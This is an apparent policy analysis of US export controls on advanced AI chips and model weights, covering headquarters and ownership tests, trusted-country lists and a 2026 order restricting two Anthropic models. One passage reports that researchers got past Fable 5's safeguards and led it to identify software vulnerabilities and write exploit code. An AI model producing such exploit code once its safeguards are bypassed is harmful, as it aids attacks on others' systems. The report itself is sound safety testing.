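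The simplest test of where a company is headquartered is its place of incorporation, the jurisdiction where it is registered. A company has only one such place at a time, and it is easy to prove, but it may have little to do with the business. Many large Chinese technology groups have a top company incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which are not in group D:5. If "headquartered" meant "incorporated", a group run entirely from Beijing could count as headquartered there. The 2023 rule would then have missed some of the companies it was most obviously meant to cover, which is a strong reason not to use incorporation as the only test.

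A second candidate is the principal place of business, which the US Supreme Court defined in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010). Two Californians had sued the car-rental company Hertz over wages in a California state court. Hertz wanted to move the case to federal court, but could do so only if it was not a citizen of California. By statute, a corporation is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. The lower courts had decided that Hertz's principal place of business was in California because it did more business there than in any other state.

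The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach. It held that a corporation's principal place of business is its "nerve center", the place where its senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. This is normally its headquarters, provided that the corporation is actually directed from there and the office is not just where the board meets. The Court recognized that some cases would be hard, such as when senior officers work in different places and communicate over the internet. It also said that courts should disregard a supposed nerve center that was only a mail drop or a bare office with a computer.

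The nerve center test is close to the ordinary meaning of "headquarters" and would let BIS disregard a sham office in an allied country. But exporters would have to know where a customer's executives really work.

British courts developed a third test, central management and control, to decide where a company owes tax. In *De Beers v. Howe* (1906), the House of Lords held that a diamond company registered in South Africa, with its mines there, was resident in the United Kingdom for tax because its directors made the important decisions in London. Singapore uses a similar test for company tax residence.

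Central management and control usually depends on where the board makes its highest-level decisions, while the nerve center depends on where senior officers run the business. These are usually the same place, but they can differ if, for example, executives work in Singapore while the directors meet and make the real decisions in Hong Kong. The company would then be in Singapore under the American test and in Hong Kong under the British one. Since BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, the choice of test could determine whether the company needs a license for chips.

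The nerve center is probably the best of the three readings of "headquartered". It matches ordinary usage and serves the purpose of the 2023 rule, which was to reach Chinese companies operating through offices and subsidiaries abroad. But BIS asked for help with the definition, which suggests the agency did not consider the meaning settled.

### Who counts as the ultimate parent

None of these tests identifies an ultimate parent. To identify one, an exporter needs a rule about which shareholders count. The exporter then has to work out where that parent is headquartered.

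One possible rule is majority ownership. A company that owns more than half of another is its parent, and the exporter continues up the chain until it reaches a company without a majority owner. No company can have two majority owners, so this rule produces at most one ultimate parent. It also means that a company whose largest shareholder owns 49 percent has no parent.

The alternative is to define the ultimate parent as the entity that controls the company, by any means. A shareholder may be able to direct a company through special voting shares, a right to appoint directors or an agreement with other investors. Someone with few or no shares may also have control through contracts. International accounting standards define a parent by control, and under them a shareholder with less than half the votes can have control if the other shares are widely spread. Companies often name an ultimate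 parent in their annual accounts on this basis, and an exporter could reasonably start with those accounts. Control fits BIS's concern about diversion better than majority ownership does, but it is harder for an outsider to judge.

### One company under five tests

Halyard is an invented cloud company. It is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its executives and board work in Singapore, and its shares trade in New York. A group incorporated in China and run from there owns 45 percent of the shares, an Emirati state fund owns 30 percent, and public investors own the other 25 percent. Each share carries one vote.

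Suppose Halyard wants advanced chips for a data center in Germany. The exporter needs to know whether Halyard or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The table gives the result of each test on its own.

| Test | What decides it | Result for Halyard | Covered by the restriction on D:5 companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Where the company is registered | Cayman Islands | No |
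| Principal place of business | Where senior officers direct the business | Singapore | No |
| Central management and control | Where the board makes the main decisions | Singapore | No |
| Majority ownership | Who owns more than half | No parent | No |
| Control by other means | Who can direct the company in practice | Possibly the Chinese group | Yes, if the group has control |

The New York listing does not change any of these results. It may help the exporter identify the shareholders, but it does not put the company's headquarters in the United States.

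Whether the Chinese group has control depends on how the others vote. Suppose that the Emirati fund votes against it, and that a fraction t of the public shares are also voted against it. The Chinese group wins an ordinary vote if

45 > 30 + 25t,

which means t < 0.6. It therefore wins if public investors vote fewer than 60 percent of their shares, even though every vote cast by someone else is against it. If the Emirati fund abstains, the Chinese group always wins. If the fund agrees to vote with the group, they have 75 percent between them, which is enough to amend Halyard's articles of association under Cayman law.

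An exporter would probably not know about a voting agreement unless the company disclosed it, and would have to guess at turnout. The exporter might reasonably decide that Halyard has no ultimate parent, while BIS, with better information, might conclude that Halyard has a Chinese one.

The exporter also has to combine a test for identifying the parent with a test for locating it. Suppose the Chinese group does control Halyard, but the group's top company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and run from Beijing. An exporter that used control to identify the parent and incorporation to locate it would conclude that no license is needed. If it located the parent by its nerve center instead, it would conclude that a license is needed. A definition of "ultimate parent" would therefore be of limited use without a definition of "headquartered".

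Halyard would have failed every test for model weights under License Exception AIA, because the Cayman Islands, Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates were all outside the listed countries. If its executives and board had moved to London, it would have qualified under the nerve center test, assuming secure storage and no parent above it. It would still have failed under the incorporation test, or if the Chinese group counted as its ultimate parent.

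### The 50 percent rules

Other US rules avoid some of this uncertainty by stating a percentage. In September 2025 BIS issued what exporters call the Affiliates Rule, which applied license requirements to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or parts of the Treasury Department's sanctions list. According to comments by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the Entity List contained more than 3,000 parties, the Military End-User List 400 and the covered parts of the sanctions list 13,000, and the rule effectively added thousands more companies, possibly tens of thousands.

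The rule added together the holdings of different listed parties. If two of them each owned 25 percent of a company, the rule covered the company. If the two were subject to different restrictions, the stricter ones applied. The rule also covered a joint venture owned equally by a listed party and an unlisted one. Under a majority test, which requires more than half, neither partner would be the parent.

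BIS designed the threshold to match the one in Treasury's sanctions rule, under which a company is blocked if blocked persons own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. Treasury applies the threshold at each level of ownership and does not multiply the percentages. Suppose a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B. A is blocked, so B is too, although the person's economic share of B is only 25 percent. But if the person owns a quarter of each of two companies, which each own half of company C, the person's economic share of C is again 25 percent, but C is not blocked because the person's stake in each of the two companies is below the threshold.

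Treasury and BIS use the same percentage, but the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that Treasury's restrictions generally apply to transactions by US persons, while BIS's controls follow the item. A Japanese distributor reselling American equipment to a company in Vietnam could need a BIS license even if no American took part in the sale. The association also complained that BIS had given no examples of how to add up holdings in companies with several layers of ownership.

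The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it in November 2025 for one year. BIS has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. In the extension notice, BIS said that it had not yet considered the public comments and would do so in future rulemaking. As of December 2026, companies do not have to apply the rule, and the industry's questions about it remain open.

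For Halyard, the result under the Affiliates Rule would depend on whether its shareholders were on the lists. If the Chinese group was listed and the Emirati fund was not, the listed share would be 45 percent and the rule would not apply. The rule would apply if the group bought another 5 percent. If neither shareholder was listed, the rule would not apply even if the Chinese group owned all of Halyard, although the headquarters test would then clearly cover it. Ownership by a military end user also did not count unless the government had named that user on its list, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*.

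Treasury has a third 50 percent rule, for American investment in Chinese technology companies. Its current regulations, in force since January 2025, cover companies that are incorporated in China, are headquartered there or have their principal place of business there. These are separate criteria, and meeting any one is enough. The regulations also cover a company elsewhere if such parties together hold at least 50 percent of its voting interest, its equity or the voting power of its board.

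Halyard would fall below the threshold for votes and equity, but the rule would still cover it if an agreement gave the Chinese group half the votes on the board. The rule can therefore apply to some forms of control that are not visible from shareholdings alone, and investors still have a numerical threshold to check.

Congress wrote the investment program into law in December 2025. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October 2026, would implement the new law and reuse some existing definitions where the law allows. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, so the final wording is not settled. Treasury reports that it received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of the existing program.

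### What a percentage gains and what it misses

A stated percentage lets two exporters with the same ownership figures reach the same answer. Exporters can automate much of the work, and a company can tell in advance whether a new investor will bring it under the restriction. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that commercial screening services use different data and can disagree about who owns a company, so exporters may not start with the same figures. But a disagreement about ownership figures is easier to resolve than one about whether a shareholder has control.

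The disadvantage is that companies can change their ownership to stay below the threshold. A shareholder can reduce its stake from 50 to 49 percent and keep the right to choose the chief executive. The association noted that an affiliate could escape the rule by changing its ownership, whereas a company on the Entity List itself stayed restricted until the government removed it.

BIS tried to address this by adding warnings to the Affiliates Rule. It said the rule covered only ownership, not control, but told exporters to treat "significant minority ownership", overlapping boards or other signs of control by a listed party as a red flag. A separate prohibition still applied if an exporter knew that a company was a front for a listed party. BIS did not say how large a significant minority was. The association suggested criteria including board seats, special shares and agreements between minority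 shareholders to act together. Under these warnings, an exporter dealing with Halyard would still have had to investigate the 45 percent shareholder, which would have removed much of the certainty.

Lowering the threshold would catch more cases of control, but a company could then have several ultimate parents, and the test assumes only one. At 25 percent, both the Chinese group and the Emirati fund would count as Halyard's parents. Only a threshold above 50 percent rules this out. Several parents are manageable in a restriction, because BIS can require a license if any of them is in a D:5 country. In a permission such as AIA, BIS would have to decide whether every parent must be in a listed country or one is enough. The word "or" created the same ambiguity in the paragraph on weights.

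## Which countries are on the trusted lists and why

After deciding where a company was headquartered, an exporter using License Exception AIA had to check whether that country was on the list in paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the EAR. Besides the United States, the list included twelve European countries (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom), five destinations in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan), and Canada. Law firms' summaries differ on whether France was included, but BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) names it.

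The AIA list has had no effect since BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. A successor is unlikely soon, because BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The older country groups in the EAR remain in use, and several countries that BIS left off the AIA list are in the more favorable groups.

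### The criteria BIS stated

BIS said it listed countries whose governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose "ecosystem" would enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models.

BIS worded the second criterion differently for chips and for weights. The criterion for chips was that firms would use the models to advance the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. For weights, it was enough that the firms' activities might have significant economic benefits. A country with a strong AI industry and an independent foreign policy could meet the criterion for weights but not the one for chips, yet BIS used the same nineteen names for both. Officials may have chosen the names before writing the justifications, but BIS has not published an account of how it chose them.

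Neither criterion is measurable as written. BIS set no minimum standard for a country's export controls, did not explain how it had judged ecosystems, and published no findings on individual countries. It also set out no procedure for governments to apply to join. Poland therefore could not find out whether it had failed either criterion, or which one.

Paragraph (b) of the same supplement was the closest thing to a way for other countries to improve their status. It was for governments that gave the United States assurances about protecting chips. BIS could raise such a country's chip ceiling by up to 100 percent, to 1,580 million TPP, or about 100,000 advanced chips. Paragraph (b) still listed no countries in February 2025. Being listed there would not have helped a country with model weights, because the exception and the review policy for weights both referred only to paragraph (a).

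### How the list compares with other trusted lists

Country Groups A:1 to A:4 correspond to four arrangements through which governments coordinate their export controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Group A:1 does not exactly match the Wassenaar membership, because BIS leaves out Malta, Russia and Ukraine and includes Iceland, which is not among the Wassenaar states in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743*.

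BIS itself chooses the members of Group A:5, which receive the most favorable license exception treatment under the EAR, according to National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026). Under a BIS rule on drones (2026), exporters can send commercial drones that can fly for less than an hour to Group A:1 countries without a license. But for certain long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers, the rule offers a license exception only for A:5 countries. This exception, called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), comes with notification and reporting duties.

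BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021) listed 37 countries in A:5, and the August 2026 text adds only the United Arab Emirates. Seventeen of the eighteen foreign destinations on the AIA list were in A:5, and the other, Taiwan, is in the second tier, A:6. BIS therefore left off the AIA list twenty countries that it already counted among its closest export-control partners.

License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which BIS created in September 2024, covers items such as quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. A country becomes eligible for an item by adopting an equivalent control on it, so a country can be eligible for one item but not another. BIS keeps the list on its website. A government left off the IEC list knows which control it would have to adopt to be added, whereas a government left off the AIA list could not learn from the criteria what it would have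 to do.

The European Union's general export authorization EU001 lets exporters in the EU send most controlled dual-use goods without an individual license to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (with Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU list includes Iceland and Switzerland, which were not on the American AIA list, and omits South Korea and Taiwan, which were.

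| List | Main use | Destinations other than the United States | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA list | Advanced chips and closed model weights | 18 | Location and headquarters for chips; headquarters for weights, with a location outside Macau and D:5 |
| Country Group A:1 | Less sensitive items, such as small drones | 39 | Location |
| Country Group A:5 | STA and other license exceptions | 37 in January 2025, 38 since July 2026 | Mostly location |
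| License Exception IEC | Quantum, chipmaking and similar items | Varies by item | Location |
| EU001 | Most dual-use goods the EU controls | 8 | Location |

Eligibility under the other lists mostly depends on where the goods are going. A Brazilian company's factory in Norway can receive goods under EU001 because the factory is in Norway, but the same factory could not have received advanced chips under AIA.

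BIS has sometimes used A:5 as a headquarters test as well. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an exporter notifying BIS about certain less powerful chips bound for China had to say whether they were for a computing cluster and, if so, whether the cluster would serve only a company headquartered in the United States or a country in A:5 or A:6. A Polish bank's own cluster in Shanghai would have met that test, but under another section of the same rule, the bank could not have received advanced chips in Warsaw under AIA.

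### Likely reasons for inclusion

BIS did not explain why it chose any individual country, so its reasons have to be inferred from what the listed countries have in common.

Membership of the four export-control regimes, the most obvious criterion, may have been close to a requirement for the AIA list, but it cannot have been enough. Seventeen of the eighteen foreign destinations on the list belong to all four regimes, and the eighteenth, Taiwan, cannot join them because most governments do not recognize it as a state. But BIS's table also marks twelve countries left off the list as members of all four: Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Türkiye.

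Enforcement cooperation doesn't fully explain the list either. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS exempted countries from some of its Russia-related license requirements if they had adopted similar controls. All eighteen AIA destinations qualified, but so did every other EU member, along with Switzerland and Iceland. BIS may have had confidential evidence that some governments enforced their controls better than others, which could have justified a shorter list, but it published no such evidence.

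Intelligence ties fit the list much better. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share signals intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a wider group that also included Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. All fourteen countries are on the AIA list, and the only others on it are Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. New Zealand's economy is less than a third the size of Poland's, so its Five Eyes membership is a more likely reason for its inclusion than its AI industry.

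This is still only a correlation. BIS consulted the intelligence agencies while preparing the rule but did not give intelligence sharing as a criterion. The group also consists of rich Western democracies, which would probably appear on any American list of trusted countries. Australia and the United Kingdom, for instance, have a separate exemption for defense trade under the AUKUS partnership.

Three of the remaining five countries could be on the list because of their roles in the chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory they use. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials. The Netherlands, already in the intelligence group, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls on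 chipmaking equipment after American requests, so BIS could also cite both countries as examples of its first criterion.

Chip production did not depend on a country being on the list, however. BIS created a separate license exception for manufacturing, which private companies could use anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, as long as they were not headquartered or ultimately owned there. TSMC could have relied on it even if BIS had left Taiwan out. Taiwan's inclusion let its companies buy large numbers of advanced chips for their own use and hold the weights of American models. The most plausible reason for including Taiwan is that Washington wanted to keep the cooperation of governments whose companies it could not replace.

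The remaining countries are Finland and Ireland. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and hosts one of Europe's largest supercomputers. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters and large data centers in Ireland. The supercomputer or the companies' presence in Ireland could count as an AI "ecosystem", but Switzerland could have made a similar case.

### The countries left out

The omitted countries fall into two groups, as the table shows. Poland, Portugal, the Baltic states and Switzerland had a better standing in the EAR than Taiwan. Israel and Singapore had the same A:6 status as Taiwan and were in none of the four regimes.

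| Country | AIA list | A:1 | A:5 | EU001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Portugal | No | Yes | Yes | EU member |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | No | Yes | Yes | EU member |
| Switzerland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | No | No | No |

The Baltic states' absence from the Missile Technology Control Regime is a possible but weak reason for leaving them out, because missile technology has little to do with AI chips and BIS included them in A:5 anyway. Poland and Portugal are members, so this reason does not apply to them. BIS may have doubted that their AI industries were large enough to matter, or it may have wanted a short list.

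Switzerland is the hardest omission to explain by the stated criteria. It belongs to all four regimes, has a national supercomputing center, and hosts large research offices of American AI companies. Its neutrality could have counted against it under the wording for chips, which required firms to advance the common security interests of the United States and its partners. However, BIS included Ireland, which is also militarily neutral.

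Israel has one of the strongest technology industries of any omitted country, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, employs thousands of engineers there. But BIS places Israel in groups D:2, D:3 and D:4 because of concerns about nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. These older concerns may have made officials reluctant to give it unrestricted access. Taiwan is in only one of these groups, D:3.

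Singapore was probably left off the AIA list because of the risk of diversion. It is a major center for reselling and shipping electronics, and in November 2026 BIS named it as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of chip diversion. That decision came almost two years after the AIA list, so it is only indirect evidence of what officials thought in January 2025.

BIS never enforced the rule, so no omitted country lost access to chips or weights through it. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes the policy BIS followed instead. Apart from the 2023 restriction on companies from Macau and D:5 countries, BIS enforced the license requirement on advanced chips only for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. A Polish company in Warsaw could buy the chips without a license, and so could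 an Israeli company in Tel Aviv, because Israel was in A:6 as well as D:4.

### The dispute over a short list

The AIA list included ten of the EU's 27 member states. On the day BIS announced the rule, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states and their companies. They argued that selling advanced chips to the whole EU was in the United States' own security interest. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also objected to his country's treatment.

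The commissioners' objection was partly practical. EU law lets companies from one member state set up business in another and move most dual-use goods between member states without a license. Under the American rule, a German company that had received chips through AIA would have needed permission from BIS to send them to its own data center in Poland.

Eligibility to receive model weights under AIA depended on where a company was headquartered. A German company in Frankfurt could have received them, while the Frankfurt branch of a Polish company could not. The German company could also have stored a copy at a secure branch in Warsaw, although no Polish company was eligible to hold one there.

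The list also divided NATO, including 13 of its 32 members, counting the United States, and leaving out 19. It excluded Poland, which in 2024 spent a larger share of its economic output on defense than any other member, but included Ireland, which is not in the alliance. NATO membership does not oblige the United States to share technology equally, and the quality of a country's export controls is separate from its military commitments. But one of BIS's criteria was the common security interests of the United States and its allies, so omitting so many allies is hard to defend without published reasons.

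The Trump administration made the same complaint when it announced the rescission in May 2025. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the risk-data company Kharon. The administration had other reasons to drop the rule, including opposition from the chip industry, so the quotation does not show how much the allies' protests influenced the decision.

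The main argument for a short list is that BIS saw an extreme risk in even one leak of weights. BIS also wanted each generation of models to spread in stages, so that developers and governments could first study the risks and develop safeguards. A short list would have slowed the spread of copies while they did so.

The effect of a longer list is easy to illustrate. Suppose that each listed foreign country adds an independent 1 percent chance per year that someone steals a copy of a particular model. With n countries, the chance of at least one theft is

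1 − 0.99^n.

This gives about 17 percent a year for the eighteen foreign countries on the AIA list, and about 32 percent for a list of 38 (the A:5 countries of January 2025 plus Taiwan). The 1 percent figure is invented, but the comparison shows why officials might exclude a country they considered fairly safe.

The weakness of this argument is that thieves attack facilities, and an eligible company could store weights in almost any country. Ten British companies each storing a copy in Malaysia could easily create more risk than one secure data center in Warsaw. The number of copies and the security of each site matter more than the number of countries on the list. A short list reduced the risk only if it reduced the number of companies holding weights or excluded companies more likely to pass them on.

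There is also a diplomatic argument for starting with a short list, although BIS did not make that argument. Adding a country later pleases its government, while removing an ally is likely to cause a public dispute. A short list would have let the United States offer membership in return for stronger export controls, but BIS would have had to tell governments what they needed to do to qualify.

### When a company's home country is added or dropped

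A change to the list affects business in the country concerned under a location test, but under a headquarters test it can affect that country's companies wherever they operate.

Suppose BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and later added Poland to the AIA list. A Polish AI company with a branch in Frankfurt and no foreign parent would have become eligible for chips at both sites, subject to the certification. It could also have received model weights without a license. Before the change, BIS would have reviewed any application to send them under a presumption of denial.

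The company's suppliers would have gained too. The certification that a German cloud provider signed for its chips would have stopped it from renting them to the Polish company to train a model covered by 4E091. Because the certification referred to the list in supplement no. 5 rather than naming countries, the provider could have rented the chips to the company for that purpose once Poland was on the list.

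If BIS had instead removed Germany, German companies would have lost access to new weights at all of their sites, including those in London and Tokyo. The AIA section did not require former recipients to return or delete weights they had lawfully received. But any further export would have needed a license, including an updated version of the model or a copy for another German company. A German company could have kept running its old model while competitors in listed countries moved to newer ones. Section 740.2(b) of the EAR lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke license exceptions without notice, so it could have removed Germany without warning.

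A change to the older lists shows how the two kinds of test work. BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from Country Group D:5 in February 2026, after the United States lifted its arms embargo. Until then, an exporter needed a license to send advanced chips to a Cambodian company's office in Germany, because the company was headquartered in a D:5 country. The removal ended that requirement, but exporters still needed a license to send the same chips to Cambodia itself, which remained in Country Group D:1.

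In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Its reasons included the country's military cooperation against Iran, its trade controls system and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The Emirates belong to none of the four export-control regimes, so A:5 does not require membership in them.

The change put the Emirates in the same group as Germany and Japan, but Emirati companies gained less than that suggests. BIS still required a license for advanced chips going to the Emirates, except for government agencies and companies it had approved by name, and it applied a similar restriction to STA. It expected the whole rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year.

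In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that it might downgrade the export-control status of a country that tolerated evasion of the new controls. Since most uses of Country Group A:5 depend on location, removing a country from the group would mainly affect sites in that country, including those of American companies. Foreign offices of companies headquartered there would be largely unaffected unless BIS also added the country to a headquarters test.

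## Approving named organizations instead of countries

A government can also decide who may receive a model by approving organizations one at a time. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The approvals mattered for only four days, because the department then dropped the license requirement altogether.

### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

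Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

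At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a notice from BIS that a specific company needs a license for particular exports. The letter required a license to export, reexport or transfer either model to any foreign person. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and the Commerce Department threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

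Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not tell which users were foreign. R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* explains that this is hard for any cloud service because customers sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality, and they can disguise their location with a commercial virtual private network. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals working in San Francisco.

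In a second letter, sent on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations named in an annex, their foreign-national employees, and Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex contained more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline.

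Under the first letter, an American organization needed an exemption only if it had foreign staff, as most large organizations do. Lutnick exempted the employees along with the organization, so Anthropic could serve a whole company without checking each person's nationality.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and no license requirement from the June letters remains in force. He cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

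Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. If so, the demonstration does not explain why Commerce restricted only these two models. The government may have had other evidence, but it did not publish any.

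### How the letters differed from AIA

License Exception AIA relaxed a requirement that applied to every developer of a sufficiently advanced closed model. The June requirement applied to two models from one company, and Commerce imposed it without setting a technical threshold. A competitor with a similar model could not tell from the letter whether it would face the same requirement.

AIA also concerned only possession of the weights, but in June the Commerce Department also treated using a model over a network as an export. The letters therefore affected millions of people who would never have held a copy of the weights.

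Under AIA, a British firm could qualify based on where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered. Under the second letter, only listed organizations qualified, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. There was no test or application form through which a British bank could qualify.

AIA would not have protected the bank even if BIS had been enforcing it. Section 744.22 of the EAR, one of the provisions Commerce cited, overrides all license exceptions except a narrow one for the US government's own use. An allied company relying on AIA could have lost its eligibility for a particular model within hours, with no change to the country list.

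### What allied users lost

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The British government asked Washington for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restriction globally than for one ally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

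Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for vulnerabilities. That figure shows how many organizations wanted such a model, but it does not measure the loss from the order, because the order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that its other models would keep working.

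Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude from the case that access to a frontier model is a privilege that the developer's home state can withdraw in days, without notice and regardless of alliances. A customer's ordinary plans for a supplier's failure do not help, because the supplier is working normally but the law forbids it to provide the service. They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

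Woodward and Rogoyski describe the exposure of allied networks as a future risk, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. They also doubt that most countries can afford to train their own frontier models. Among other measures, they recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access and run models on computers within their own borders where possible.

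In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis argues that people should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The shutdown hit American customers just as hard, which supports him on intent. But Woodward and Rogoyski's argument does not depend on intent, because a hospital in Lyon that loses a model is in the same position whether Washington was targeting France or had not considered it.

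Ending the license requirement also did not give every ally immediate access. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on expanding Mythos 5 to international partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without prior testing by the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. No export license requirement applied in September, so a developer's decisions can also keep allies from getting a model.

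### Whether remote access is an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds in the first letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

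The second ground fits the order poorly. A risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence might justify requiring a license for exports to China, or to places from which Chinese agencies could obtain the model, but Commerce required one even for a Canadian programmer in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for seeing a risk, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. On the first ground, four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

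Both grounds also require that using a model over a network count as an export. BIS had taken the opposite position on cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use as outside the export rules if the provider transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

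Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines what counts as a deemed export. Inside the United States, a deemed export occurs only if someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code.

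The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal the model indirectly. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make each conversation with a model a release.

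Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, under which the company exports the model's answers. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, and an answer could contain such information, for example if it explained how to build a controlled hacking tool. This theory would justify blocking certain answers more convincingly than blocking every foreign user. Commerce did not rely on it. Instead, Commerce restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help to build.

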